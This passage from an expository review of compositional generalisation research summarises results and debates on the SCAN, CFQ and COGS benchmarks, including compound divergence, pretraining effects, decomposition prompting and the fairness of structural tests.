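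A more specific change works much better. Jiang and Bansal (2021), in *Inducing Transformer's Compositional Generalization Ability via Auxiliary Sequence Prediction Tasks*, adapted other researchers' design for recurrent networks. The design gives every word two embeddings. The model uses the "functional" embedding to work out the command's structure and where to attend, and the "primitive" embedding to choose the action. "Jump" and "walk" can then have similar functional embeddings and still lead to different actions. Training keeps the two kinds of information apart by adding noise to both embeddings and penalising large values.

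This transformer got 95.8% on "jump" but 0% on the length split. When asked to "jump around left twice", it often wrote the answer for "thrice" or stopped one repetition short of it. Jiang and Bansal concluded that it had matched the command to a similar one from training instead of applying "twice" to a phrase.

They therefore trained the model to write two additional sequences along with the actions. One counts down the repetitions, and the other counts down the actions within each repetition:

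| "Walk left thrice" | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | LTURN | WALK | LTURN | WALK | LTURN | WALK |
| Repetitions still to come | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Actions left in this repetition | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With both sequences, accuracy on longer commands rose from 0% to 100%. On the development set, which researchers use to compare versions of a model, the first sequence alone gave 0.8% and the second alone 24.6%. The model produces the counts itself during the test, so it gets no extra information about the command. But the researchers used a program based on SCAN's grammar to generate the counts for training, which supplied the structure that the model had failed to find. The experiment shows that a transformer can learn and use that structure, but it doesn't show that a transformer will discover it from commands and actions alone.

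Jiang and Bansal's comparison with other models shows that "jump" and length are separate problems:

| Model | "Jump" | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Transformer with two embeddings per word | 95.8% | 0.0% |
| The same, with both additional sequences (best run) | 98.5% | 100% |
| T5-11B, pretrained on a large amount of text | 98.3% | 3.3% |
| LANE, with separate modules for finding and applying functions | 100% | 100% |

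T5-11B had presumably learned from ordinary text that "jump" is a verb like "walk", so the word was much less isolated for this model than it is in the SCAN data. That knowledge did not help the model with longer commands.

Other researchers have changed the data. Some automatically create new training commands by swapping words that occur in similar contexts. Patel and colleagues object that this puts combinations with "jump" into the training set, so a high score no longer shows that the model can generalise to them. Katrapati and Shrivastava (2025), in *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?*, extracted templates from the training commands, such as a phrase containing "around" and "twice" with empty slots for the other words. Their program replaces the words in the slots with placeholders, and puts the corresponding actions back after the transformer has produced its output. This removes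 much of the difficulty of an isolated verb for the network, but accuracy was still only 47.8% on "jump" and about 20% on "around right". One reason is that the templates can be wrong. "Turn around right" and "walk around right" look the same once a placeholder replaces the verb, but their correct outputs have different structures.

Noviello, Beger and colleagues (2025), in *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization*, went further in this direction and got over 99% on every split they tested. A separate program extracts explicit rules from examples and decides which rule to apply first. A small transformer, trained on random artificial grammars instead of SCAN, then carries out one step at a time, while the program stores intermediate results under placeholders. Much of the composition takes place outside the network, so Fodor and Pylyshyn could reasonably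 call the system an implementation of a classical one. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) gives another reason for caution about high scores, arguing that SCAN doesn't necessarily test strong generalisation.

### Breaking commands into smaller ones

In 2022, large pretrained models solved SCAN without any training on it. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave OpenAI's code-davinci-002 two prompts. One contained eight examples of how to break a command into simpler ones, and the other 14 worked translations. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) illustrates the method with "look around right thrice and walk twice". The model first lists "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice". It then translates them in that order, with each answer added to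 the prompt for the next.

This method got 99.7% right on the length split. Chain-of-thought prompting, which used the same worked translations but no separate decomposition, got 16.2%, and plain examples got 16.7%. Weaker models also benefited, but less, scoring 76.0% and 60.7%. *Induced Natural Language Rationales and Interleaved Markup Tokens Enable Extrapolation* (2022) lists 8.2% for a fine-tuned GPT-3.

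To keep answers short, the model could write "LOOK" * 2 instead of LOOK LOOK, and a script expanded these expressions afterwards. The difference from chain-of-thought prompting comes from the decomposition, not this notation, which both methods used. The decomposition turns one unfamiliar command into several small steps, each close to an example in the prompt. The 13 remaining errors were also failures of single steps. In one, the model had to repeat a group of actions four times for "around" and then three times for "thrice", but wrote 9 repetitions instead of 12.

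Zhou and colleagues report the same accuracy on all the other splits, but these no longer test what they were designed to test. The prompt's examples cover the meanings of all SCAN's words, and one example is "jump left", so "jump" doesn't appear only in isolation. The model applied rules from the prompt to longer sequences than the examples showed.

Fine-tuning on SCAN remains much less successful. In May 2026, *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* reported these scores for two pretrained models:

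| Model and training | Length | "Turn left" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on correct answers | 11.9% | 69.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, best result with reinforcement learning | 23.4% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned on correct answers | 18.4% | 78.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, best result with reinforcement learning | 22.7% | 79.1% |

For reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model wrote eight answers to each command, and training made the better ones more likely. This mainly improved the model's first choice. Given several attempts, models with and without reinforcement learning did about equally well, so the fine-tuned model could often already produce the correct answer. Both models date from 2024, and the scores reflect what they learned from SCAN's training sets, not what a current model could do with a good prompt.

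### New verbs and new structures in 120 versions of SCAN

Patel and colleagues had varied only the number of verbs. In September 2026, Moisio and colleagues asked whether variety also helps with larger structures. Earlier work, including work on the meaning of English sentences, had suggested that transformers handle a known word in a new role (lexical generalisation) more easily than a known phrase structure in a new place (structural generalisation). Moisio and colleagues suspected the reason was that the datasets contained many more kinds of words than kinds of structures. They use "type diversity" to mean the number of different ways to build a phrase of a given type.

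They generated 120 versions of SCAN and trained 14 small transformers on each. Each version withheld three items from combinations:

| Type | Withheld item | Its only form in training | Added to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb | "jump" | "jump" | 0 to 90 invented verbs |
| Verb phrase | "opposite" | "walk opposite right" | 0 to 90 invented words that arrange a verb and a direction |
| Whole command | "vp2vp3vp1", which reorders three phrases | One command with three bare verbs | 0 to 16 invented words that repeat or reorder three phrases |

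One invented word was "avaa", where "a" stands for the direction and "v" for the verb. "Walk avaa left" means LTURN WALK LTURN LTURN. The model reads "avaa" as a single token, so it can't infer the order from the letters.

Accuracy was about 0–3% on all three tests with little diversity, and rose to between 60% and 90% with more diversity of the relevant type. The two structural tests were no harder than the one with "jump". The training sets were about the same size, apart from the one with no additions, so the improvement didn't come from more data.

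Other types of diversity had mixed effects. With ten added verbs, adding 90 new kinds of verb phrase raised accuracy on "jump" from 3% to 14%. With 90 added verbs, the same change lowered it from 93% to 76%. In a dataset of fixed size, more structures mean fewer examples of each, which seems to lower accuracy once the model has enough verbs to learn from.

The experiments are also evidence against compound divergence as a measure of how hard a test is, though it is commonly used as one. Compound divergence measures how differently the training and test data combine their atoms. Earlier work had found that accuracy falls as divergence increases, but in these experiments the two rose together. Adding invented words made the training data less similar to the unchanged test set, but it also gave the models more evidence for the general rule.

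The results are strong evidence that diversity helps with both kinds of generalisation, but the comparison between the two is less clear. In both structural tests, the structure is marked by a single word that the model has seen in only one command. "Opposite" is almost as isolated as "jump", although the actions it produces are well practised. Loula and colleagues' test with "around right" had no such rare word. Adding new directions to SCAN would show whether diversity solves that problem too.

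## Measuring the two kinds of novelty separately: the Freebase questions

SCAN's "jump" test mixes two kinds of novelty. The test commands are new combinations, but they also use "jump" in far more ways than the training commands do. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, proposed a way to measure the two kinds separately. For each split of a dataset into training and test items, they calculate one score for how much the atoms differ between the two sets and another for how much their combinations, or "compounds", differ. A good test of composition should have a low atom score and a high compound score.

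### Atom divergence and compound divergence

Let p_k be the share of atom k among all the atoms in the training data, and q_k its share in the test data. The Chernoff coefficient measures how much the two distributions overlap:

$$C_\alpha(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_k p_k^{\alpha}\, q_k^{1-\alpha}$$

It is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. Each divergence is 1 minus this coefficient, with a different exponent α:

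$$D_A = 1 - C_{0.5}(\text{atoms}), \qquad D_C = 1 - C_{0.1}(\text{compounds})$$

Keysers and colleagues want the training and test shares of each atom to match as closely as possible, so they use an exponent of α = 0.5, which gives the two shares equal weight. For compounds they use α = 0.1, because they care more about whether a compound occurs in training at all than about how often. Suppose a compound makes up 10% of the test compounds but only 1% of the training compounds. With α = 0.1, it adds 0.079 to the overlap, not much less than the 0.1 it would add if equally common in both. With α = 0.5, it would add 0.032.

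Their own example can serve for a full calculation:

| Training questions | Test questions |
|---|---|
| Who directed Inception? | Who produced Inception? |
| Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger? | Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger? |

The seven atoms are two question patterns, two verbs and three names. Each occurs once in training and once in the test, so its share is 1/7 in both sets. The overlap is therefore 7 × 1/7 = 1, and the atom divergence is 0.

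The compounds are the pairs of atoms that occur in the same question. The training and test sets each contain nine pairs, and four of these, such as "Who" with "Inception", occur in both. The overlap is 4 × 1/9, so the compound divergence is 1 − 4/9 ≈ 0.56.

In the real calculation, the atoms are the rules that generate a question, and the compounds are parts of the graph that shows how those rules fit together. A compound gets less weight if it usually occurs inside the same larger compound, because giving both full weight would count much the same thing twice.

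A program builds each split by starting with empty training and test sets and adding questions to them in turn. At each step, it picks the question that keeps both divergences closest to their targets, and it sometimes removes a question to avoid getting stuck. Some of its choices are random, so it can produce several splits with the same divergences.

Keysers and colleagues recommend splits that maximize compound divergence while keeping atom divergence at or below 0.02. SCAN's "jump" split has an atom divergence of 0.08, so by this standard it isn't a clean test of new combinations. But the "turn left" split has an atom divergence of 0.07, and networks did much better on it, so atom divergence alone can't explain the failure on "jump". Keysers and colleagues add that the "turn left" split has a lower compound divergence and puts 94% of the data into training, compared with 63% for "jump".

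### From English questions to database queries

SCAN has only 38 rules by their count, so they also built a larger dataset from 443 rules. Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ) contains 239,357 English questions, mostly about films and the people who make them. The model has to turn each question into a SPARQL query that searches Freebase, a public database of facts. Placeholders such as M0 and M1 replace the names, so the model doesn't have to learn them.

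One question is "Did a male film director edit and direct M0 and M1?" Its query asks whether there is an x that meets five conditions:

- x directed M0
- x directed M1
- x edited M0
- x edited M1
- x is male

All the networks that Keysers and colleagues tested got this question wrong in every run. The output printed in the paper omits the fourth condition. The training set for this split contained 1,432 questions that joined two verbs and 909 that joined two objects, but none that did both. The phrase "edit and direct" occurred 93 times. The question therefore combines familiar parts in a new way, and a careful reader could work out from the training data that two verbs and two films make four conditions.

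*Compositional Generalization in Multilingual Semantic Parsing over Wikidata* (2021) notes that Freebase had closed before CFQ appeared. The closure doesn't affect the scores, which compare the text of the model's query with the text of the correct one. A query with the right conditions in the wrong order therefore counts as an error, but such cases made up less than 2% of the test set that Keysers and colleagues examined.

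### Random splits and maximum-divergence splits

Keysers and colleagues made three maximum-divergence splits of CFQ (MCD1, MCD2 and MCD3), each with about 96,000 training questions, 12,000 test questions and a compound divergence between 0.69 and 0.71. Google's blog post about the project, *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2020), gives 0.7 as the maximum the team could reach. Splitting the questions by the length of their queries gives a divergence of only 0.18. Training and test questions from MCD1 look much alike to a human reader.

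The team trained three kinds of network from scratch: an LSTM (a recurrent network) with attention, a standard transformer, and a Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly.

| Network | CFQ, random split | CFQ, maximum divergence | SCAN, random split | SCAN, maximum divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 97.4% | 14.9% | 99.9% | 6.1% |
| Transformer | 98.5% | 17.9% | 100% | 1.1% |
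| Universal Transformer | 98.0% | 18.9% | 99.9% | 1.2% |

More data of the same kind would probably not have closed the gap. On random splits, the networks' accuracy stayed above 95% with a tenth of the training questions, while on high-divergence splits accuracy had largely levelled off by 80,000 questions.

They also made splits at intermediate levels of compound divergence, in steps of 0.1, and accuracy fell steadily as divergence rose. Compound divergence accounted for 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy between splits, while the difference in length between training and test items accounted for only 11% to 22%.

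Length still matters. In the maximum-divergence splits, training queries are on average 16% to 27% shorter than test queries, and when the networks made mistakes on MCD1, their queries tended to be about 20% too short. The split by query length was also harder than its low compound divergence would suggest.

Splits with nearly the same divergence can also differ a lot in difficulty. The networks got between 29% and 37% right on MCD1, so given the averages in the table, they must have scored around 10% on MCD2 and MCD3. The two measures don't capture what makes those splits so much harder.

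### Pretrained models and decomposition, 2020 to 2026

Methods designed for SCAN did not transfer to the Freebase questions. Furrer, van Zee and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, tested a network with separate embeddings for structure and meaning, which does well on "jump", and another designed to learn algorithms. Neither did significantly better than general-purpose networks on the maximum-divergence splits.

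Pretraining on ordinary text helped more. Furrer and colleagues fine-tuned versions of T5, Google's pretrained transformer, and accuracy rose with the size of the model, though only on questions of lengths that occurred in training. They suggest that pretraining mainly helps a model to substitute similar words and phrases for each other. (T5 had a small new-atom problem of its own: its vocabulary has no curly brackets, which SPARQL requires, so the researchers accepted the token for unknown symbols instead.)

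They got their best result, 42.1%, by also simplifying the queries. "Did M0 and M1 direct M2 and M3?" normally requires four conditions, but their version groups the entities as {M0, M1} directed {M2, M3}, which is much closer to the English. A program expands the groups afterwards. The table shows later results from this idea and other approaches.

| Year | Model and method | MCD1 | MCD2 | MCD3 | Average |
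|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | T5-3B, fine-tuned | 65.0% | 41.0% | 42.6% | 49.5% |
| 2021 | T5-3B, fine-tuned on simplified queries | 88.4% | 85.3% | 77.9% | 83.9% |
| 2021 | LeAR, a specialised network that learns a grammar | 91.7% | 89.2% | 91.7% | 90.9% |
| 2022 | code-davinci-002, with decomposition prompts | 94.3% | 95.3% | 95.5% | 95.0% |
| 2026 | Qwen 2.5 7B, best average with reinforcement learning | 89.2% | 77.3% | 75.9% | 80.8% |
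| 2026 | Llama 3.1 8B, best average with reinforcement learning | 92.1% | 76.2% | 83.4% | 83.9% |

Changing only the form of T5-3B's output, with the same questions and the same split, raised its average accuracy by 34 points. Much of the earlier failure must therefore have come from having to spell out the conditions in SPARQL, not from an inability to understand new combinations of English phrases.

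The 95.0% comes from *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models*, which adapted least-to-most prompting, the method that had solved SCAN. On SCAN, the model could translate each part of a command separately. That doesn't work on CFQ, where "a art director" (the dataset's own grammar) becomes a relation to a film in one question and a person's profession in another. The model first works out the question's grammatical structure through a series of prompts. A program then uses this structure to select 4 to 35 relevant examples from a pool of 1,000 training questions. Finally, the model translates a series of complete but simpler questions before the full one.

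On a sample of 500 questions from MCD1, prompting with decomposition got 94.4% right, compared with 87.2% for chain-of-thought prompting and 80.8% for prompting with plain examples. Most of the improvement over the networks trained from scratch was therefore achieved without decomposition.

OpenAI's model may have seen CFQ during pretraining, since the dataset was public. The paper argues against memorisation, noting that plain examples did worse and that the simpler questions were new. Memorised answers are therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, but they could still have contributed to all three scores. The prompts also supplied a lot of grammatical guidance, much as the extra counting sequences did for SCAN.

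*Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* reported the 2026 results, using the same two 2024 models as on SCAN. Fine-tuning on correct answers alone gave averages of 81.1% for Llama and 78.7% for Qwen, so reinforcement learning added only two or three points. On MCD3, Llama's queries contained 98.7% of the correct entities and relations, and their structure was right at 90.5% of positions, so most of the remaining errors were in how the model arranged the parts. When the models without reinforcement learning made mistakes, they also relied more on three-token sequences common in training.

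### The dispute over what the measure explains

Moisio and colleagues object that the method uses only the inputs or only the outputs, whereas compositionality concerns how inputs determine outputs. If "two hens" were an irregular exception in the toy language, with the output "hen", the divergences calculated from the phrases would stay the same, but a learner could no longer work out the answer. This is less of a problem in CFQ, because its rules also cover the steps from question to query and apply in the same way in every context. But the dataset's design, not the divergence scores, guarantees that consistency.

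The scores also depend on what counts as an atom. Suppose the training phrases are "cat" and "two dogs", and the test phrases are "dog" and "two cats". If the plural ending is a separate atom, both sides contain the same four atoms and the atom divergence is 0. If "cats" and "dogs" are single atoms, the two sides share only "two" and the divergence is 0.67. CFQ avoids some of this arbitrariness because its creators wrote the rules and recorded every use of them. Ordinary text has no such record, so Li and colleagues had to choose the units for their translation test themselves.

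Researchers also have to choose what counts as a compound. In the film-question example, the compound divergence was 0.56 when pairs of atoms counted as compounds. If only whole questions count, it is 1, since no test question occurs in training.

The results on the versions of SCAN with invented words present a more serious conflict. Moisio and colleagues report that accuracy rose with compound divergence, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.96 in the three tests, and with atom divergence, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.97. Keysers and colleagues had found that accuracy fell as compound divergence rose, and suggested that compound divergence captures the core difficulty these networks have with composition.

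An example shows how both results are possible. Suppose training and test use the same four verbs equally often, so the atom divergence is 0. Adding twelve equally common verbs to the training data alone raises it to 0.5, because each original verb's share of the training data falls from 1/4 to 1/16. Adding them to the test data alone has the same effect on the score, even though the first change gives the model more evidence about how verbs work and the second tests it on twelve new atoms. Compound divergence also rises when the training data contain extra compounds that the test never uses, although it isn't symmetrical like atom divergence.

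Moisio and colleagues conclude that compound divergence is too vague to serve as a general measure of how well a split tests composition. They acknowledge that the divergence in their own experiments came from greater variety in the training data. Keysers and colleagues divided a fixed set of questions in different ways and kept atom divergence close to zero. The correlation they found still holds for such splits, but it doesn't justify using compound divergence to compare datasets with different vocabularies or grammars.

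Within a single dataset, the measure has clear advantages over hand-designed splits. Furrer and colleagues argue that maximum-divergence splits are fair, because the individual rules are about equally common in training and test, and demanding, because the combinations differ as much as possible. A split that isolates one verb tests only one gap, and a network can be designed to fill it. *-CFQ* (2020) notes that accuracy also fell as compound divergence rose for networks designed to generalise compositionally, and that T5's pretraining did not overcome this. The two later systems that averaged above 90% show that high divergence doesn't make a test unsolvable, but they relied on a built-in way of learning grammar or on detailed prompts for breaking questions down.

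## Known words in new roles and known phrases in new places

Compound divergence measures how much the training and test sentences differ, but it doesn't identify which difference a network fails to handle. *COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) instead leaves 21 specific uses of words and phrases out of a set of English training sentences and tests each with 1,000 new sentences. Eighteen of these uses involve single words, and three involve whole phrases. Within a few years, transformers could handle nearly all the omitted uses of words but still got almost nothing right on those of phrases. Researchers have blamed the transformer's architecture, the unfairness of the test and the notation of the answers. Moisio and colleagues instead blame a lack of variety in the training data, as they do for SCAN.

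### From sentences to logical forms

In COGS, the model reads an English sentence and writes its logical form, a formula that records who did what to whom. For "A hedgehog ate the cake", the correct output is

$$*\text{cake}(x_4)\,;\ \text{hedgehog}(x_1)\ \text{AND}\ \text{eat.agent}(x_2,x_1)\ \text{AND}\ \text{eat.theme}(x_2,x_4)$$

Each number is the position of a word in the sentence, counting from 0. So x₁ is a hedgehog, x₄ is the cake (the asterisk stands for "the"), and x₂ is an event of eating. The hedgehog is the agent, which does the eating, and the cake is the theme, which gets eaten.

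The 18 gaps involving words test lexical generalisation. For example, "hedgehog" occurs in only one training sentence, as the subject, and the model must then interpret sentences like "The baby liked the hedgehog", where it is the object. Many other nouns occur in both roles in training. Some test sentences also put the word inside another clause, as in "A girl said that Emma called the hedgehog", which Hadley required for strong systematicity.

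The three gaps for phrases test structural generalisation. The training set contains sentences like "Noah ate the cake on the plate", where the prepositional phrase "on the plate" describes the object. It contains no sentence where such a phrase describes the subject, so "The cake on the table burned" is new. The other two tests use deeper nesting. Clauses and prepositional phrases are nested at most two deep in training, as in "Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced", but three to twelve deep in the test.

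Kim and Linzen trained a small transformer and two recurrent networks from scratch on 24,155 examples. All three got at least 96% right on in-distribution sentences. On the 21 gaps, the transformer averaged 35%, and the recurrent networks averaged 16% and 32%. Kim and Linzen then repeated the experiment with 100 training examples of each tested word instead of one. The table shows some of the transformer's results.

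| Training | Test | Accuracy, 1 example | Accuracy, 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| A **hedgehog** ate the cake | The baby liked the **hedgehog** | 31% | 86% |
| Henry liked a **cockroach** | The **cockroach** ate the bat | 87% | 86% |
| **shark** (by itself) | A chief heard the **shark** | 6% | 82% |
| The crocodile **blessed** William | A muffin was **blessed** | 99% | 99% |
| Noah ate **the cake on the plate** | **The cake on the table** burned | 0% | 0% |
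| Clauses nested up to two deep | Clauses nested three to twelve deep | 0% | 0% |

The average across all 18 lexical cases rose from 41% to about 73%. The extra examples did not help with the structural cases, because those don't depend on any particular word.

Names were usually harder than common nouns. With one example, the transformer got 45% right when a name moved from object to subject, compared with 87% for a common noun. Kim and Linzen suggest this is because COGS contains only 100 names but 403 common nouns. That would fit the results on SCAN, where accuracy on "jump" rose with the number of other verbs.

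### Later models and a larger test

Wu, Manning and Potts (2023), in *ReCOGS*, collected published results for later models, including these:

| Model | Lexical cases | Prepositional phrase in subject | Deeper clauses | Deeper prepositional phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with relative positions and longer training | 95% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Network with a built-in lexicon | 96% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
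| BART, pretrained | 91% | 0% | 0% | 12% |
| T5, pretrained | 97% | 0% | 0% | 9% |
| Pretrained transformer modified for better-structured representations | 99% | 0% | 25% | 35% |

The last model had an advantage because its developers chose its settings using samples from the test. A meta-learning method, which trains a model on many small generalisation tasks, reached 88% on words but 0% on all three structural cases.

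Since 18 of the 21 cases are lexical, a model can score 86% overall without getting any structural sentences right. Ontañón and colleagues' design changes had hardly affected "jump", but on COGS they raised a small transformer's score from 17.7% to 52.0% by letting it copy words from the input, and to 78.4% with a different output format based on tagging. All of this improvement could have come from the lexical cases. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) still describes the same pattern, with accuracy near 90% on lexical cases and near 0% on structural ones.

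SLOG, a 2023 test set from another team, has 17 structural cases. *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026) lists six on nesting depth, four on the position of descriptive phrases, one on relative clauses with a different missing part, and six on questions. Small transformers get nearly all simple active questions right, but they averaged only 27.7% on 13 harder cases in tests by Moisio and colleagues. Additional pretraining can help somewhat. In *Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations* (2024), training T5 to transform sentences according to their grammar improved its accuracy on one kind of deep nesting by 8 or 14 points, depending on the version.

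### Replacing "hedgehog" with something T5 had never read

The high lexical scores of pretrained models partly reflect a flaw in the test. COGS controls which grammatical roles "hedgehog" appears in only if the model was trained on nothing else. T5 was pretrained on about a trillion tokens of web text, which almost certainly contains "hedgehog" as a grammatical object, so "The baby liked the hedgehog" is hardly a new combination for it.

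In 2022, researchers replaced the tested words in both the training and the test sentences. Some versions used made-up strings such as "bahufowu" and "dvalcxw", which did not occur in T5's pretraining text but which T5 splits into familiar subwords. Others used single tokens with new or unused vectors. They then fine-tuned T5 until it made no errors on the training sentences that contained replacements.

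An additional control test puts the replacement words in new sentences but keeps each one in the role it had in training. For example, if "bahufowu" was a subject in training, it is a subject here too.

| Tested words | All 21 cases | Lexical cases only | Control test, same role as in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original English words | 83% | 96% | 97% |
| Made-up strings | 64–69% | 74–80% | 70–78% |
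| New tokens, random vectors | 32% | 37% | 79% |
| New tokens, average of existing vectors plus noise | 6% | 7% | 38% |
| Tokens that pretraining left unused | 6% | 7% | 40% |

In *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, Orhan (2021) had reported a score of about 83% with the original words. The experiment shows that this score overstated T5's ability to generalise from a single example by 14 to 19 points if the new word is a string of known pieces, and by at least 51 points if it is a new token.

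The control test helps to explain these drops. With made-up strings, T5 did about as well in new roles as in the old one, so its difficulty was with the unfamiliar word, not with moving it. With new tokens that had random vectors, it got 79% right in the old role but only 37% in new ones. T5 apparently composes well with made-up strings, which are new combinations of known atoms, but badly with new tokens, which are atoms it knows only from its few fine-tuning examples.

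About 97% of T5's outputs in the lexical cases contained at least one of the new tokens, but the formulas around them were wrong. This failure is different from being unable to write an unseen variable name.

With new tokens, a small T5 without any pretraining scored 75% overall and 87% on the lexical cases, while the fully pretrained version of the same size scored 28% overall. The researchers concluded that pretraining damages the ability to compose with new vectors. But accuracy did not fall steadily as the amount of pretraining text grew. It was 52% after 50 million tokens, 79% after 100 million and 72% after a billion. The fully pretrained model also used a different collection of text, so the amount may not be the only reason for its low score. Its other weights may have come to depend on features of trained vectors, as in the models that Anand and colleagues studied.

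*The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) confirmed on further datasets that replacing the words hurts pretrained models but not models trained from scratch. But familiarity with the words can't be the only benefit of pretraining. Orhan found that pretraining only on non-English text, or only on program code, also improved results on COGS and SCAN, and such data should contain few English sentences with test words like "hedgehog".

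Nobody has made a similar correction for structures, because it would require removing every sentence with a given structure from the pretraining data. The correction would probably make little difference, since pretraining hardly helped with structures. T5 got 5.3% of the structural cases right, and the largest version got 0.6%.

### The case against the architecture

Kim and Linzen concluded that putting known phrases in new places is harder than putting known words in new roles, for both transformers and recurrent networks. Yuekun Yao and Alexander Koller made a broader claim in the title of their 2022 paper, *Structural Generalization Is Hard for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*. These models turn one string of tokens into another without building a grammatical tree.

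*Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) suggests why known words in new roles might be easier than known phrases in new places. The lexical tests reuse sentence structures from training, so the model only needs to learn to "fill fixed templates". "The baby liked the hedgehog" fits a template that appeared in training with other nouns. "The cake on the table burned" doesn't fit any template from training, so the model has to build the meaning of the subject and then combine it with the verb. On this view, a model needs a component that does this explicitly, as a parser does.

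The main evidence is that so many different models scored zero. Making the transformer about five times larger did not help, as its average over all 21 cases fell to 20%, with very large differences between runs. But most of these results come from one dataset and its variants, so a peculiarity of that dataset could affect every model. T5's training text must have contained many English subjects like "the cake on the table", yet T5 still scored 0 when such phrases moved to the subject. It may have processed the phrase correctly but failed to write the formula in the required way.

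### Whether the structural test is fair

A learner that sees prepositional phrases only in objects could reasonably conclude that they don't belong in subjects. Wu and colleagues point out that subjects and objects differ in many ways in real languages, and that children presumably learn some of these differences from what they never hear.

Geiger and colleagues make this objection precise in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, which proposes a standard of fairness. A test is fair only if training shows every grammatical rule, such as the one that combines a subject with a verb phrase, with every kind of input the rule receives in the test. A learner could then answer every test item just by storing pairs of rules and inputs in a table and looking them up step by step.

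"The hedgehog" and "the cake" have logical forms of the same shape, so they count as the same kind of input, and the hedgehog test is fair. "The cake on the table" has a different shape because it contains two things and a relation between them. The rule that combines subjects with verb phrases has never received such an input, so the test is unfair. The two nesting tests are also unfair by this standard.

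In 2025, Jabbar and colleagues argued that the subject test isn't even well-posed. Moisio and colleagues summarise their evidence:

- A lexical test becomes harder if the tested word no longer occurs in the same contexts as other words of its class.
- The structural test becomes easier if some of its sentences are added to the training set.
- Pretrained language models, which have already seen the structure, have no trouble with it.

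Moisio and colleagues reply that these results show only that the structural test is harder than the lexical ones, not that it lacks a right answer. They also find the fairness standard inconsistent, because Geiger and colleagues introduce it as sufficient for fairness and then call it a minimal requirement. If it were a requirement, no fair test could ask a model to generalise to a new structure. Yet people readily understand sentences whose subjects have a structure they have probably never seen, such as a long clause about a hedgehog that ate a cake and went to sleep in its burrow.

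This comparison with people is weaker than it looks, because adults have read many sentences with complicated subjects. Even young children hear some. In a collection of speech to children, Kim and Linzen found 13 sentences with a prepositional phrase in the subject and over 100 with one in the object. Children also hear fragments such as "a disk from a game", which show that a noun can take a prepositional phrase without being an object. No one has tested whether people would extend the structure to subjects without such evidence.

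### Details of the formulas

Wu and colleagues traced much of the failure to the notation. In the nesting tests, part of the problem is new atoms, because deeper sentences are longer and variables take their numbers from word positions. If 47 is the highest number in training, a longer sentence may require 48, a token the model has never written.

Kim and Linzen doubted that unfamiliar variable numbers were the main cause of the errors on deep nesting. Only 0.5% of those errors had the right structure with wrong numbers, while 90.3% of the outputs stopped too early. But the models could have stopped early because the sentences were long, rather than because they were deeply nested. To separate length from depth, Wu and colleagues joined existing training sentences into longer ones and renumbered the variables. This added no deeper nesting, but the models then did far better on unseen depths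 than any published model had. Most of the original failure was therefore due to length and unfamiliar numbers.

With prepositional phrases in subjects, the order of the formula also matters. COGS sorts its terms by variable number. Leaving out the terms that introduce the nouns, the two example sentences become:

- Noah ate the cake on the plate: eat.agent(x₁, Noah) AND eat.theme(x₁, x₃) AND **cake.nmod.on(x₃, x₆)**
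- The cake on the table burned: **cake.nmod.on(x₁, x₄)** AND burn.theme(x₅, x₁)

The "nmod" term represents the prepositional phrase. In training, it never comes first after the nouns and never describes a subject's variable, such as the x₁ in the second formula. A network can learn both regularities, though neither has anything to do with meaning. Wu and colleagues examined standard models and found no outputs in which the "nmod" term came first.

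They then changed the training data in several ways, but the data never included the tested structure. The table shows the effect on prepositional phrases in subjects.

| Change to the training data | Transformer | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Some objects moved to the front, as in "The box in the tent Emma was lent" | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| The same, plus "um" inserted at random | 20.5% | 8.7% |
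| Phrases like "a leaf painting the spaceship" added, with their own label | 24.7% | 54.9% |
| The same phrases, with the label "nmod" | 82.7% | 88.7% |

The first two changes are good evidence that position matters, but they leave accuracy on phrases in new places far below accuracy on words in new roles. The last change makes the test much easier. As Moisio and colleagues point out, if "a leaf painting the spaceship" has the same kind of formula as "a leaf on the spaceship", then "painting" is in effect another preposition. The model has already seen this structure in subjects and only has to use it with "on", which is lexical generalisation.

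Notation affects the lexical cases too. COGS writes each variable as three tokens: "x", an underscore and a number. When Wu and colleagues removed the "x" and the underscore, a transformer's accuracy rose from 62.4% to 81.1% on sentences whose object was a name that had appeared in training only by itself. This may be because "x" follows a comma about ten times as often as the most common name does, so the model tends to write "x" where a name belongs.

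Simpler notation can also remove part of the task. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) cites structural accuracy of 10% on a version of COGS without variables. But Wu and colleagues object that in this version, "A zebra needs to walk" could mean that one zebra needs another to walk. Their revision, ReCOGS, keeps the variables but numbers them randomly, and accepts any answer with the right meaning. On ReCOGS, the transformer got only 4.5% right on prepositional phrases in subjects, and the recurrent network got 13.4%. The original notation helps explain why scores were exactly zero, but both models still get most of these sentences wrong with the revised notation.

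### More kinds of noun phrase

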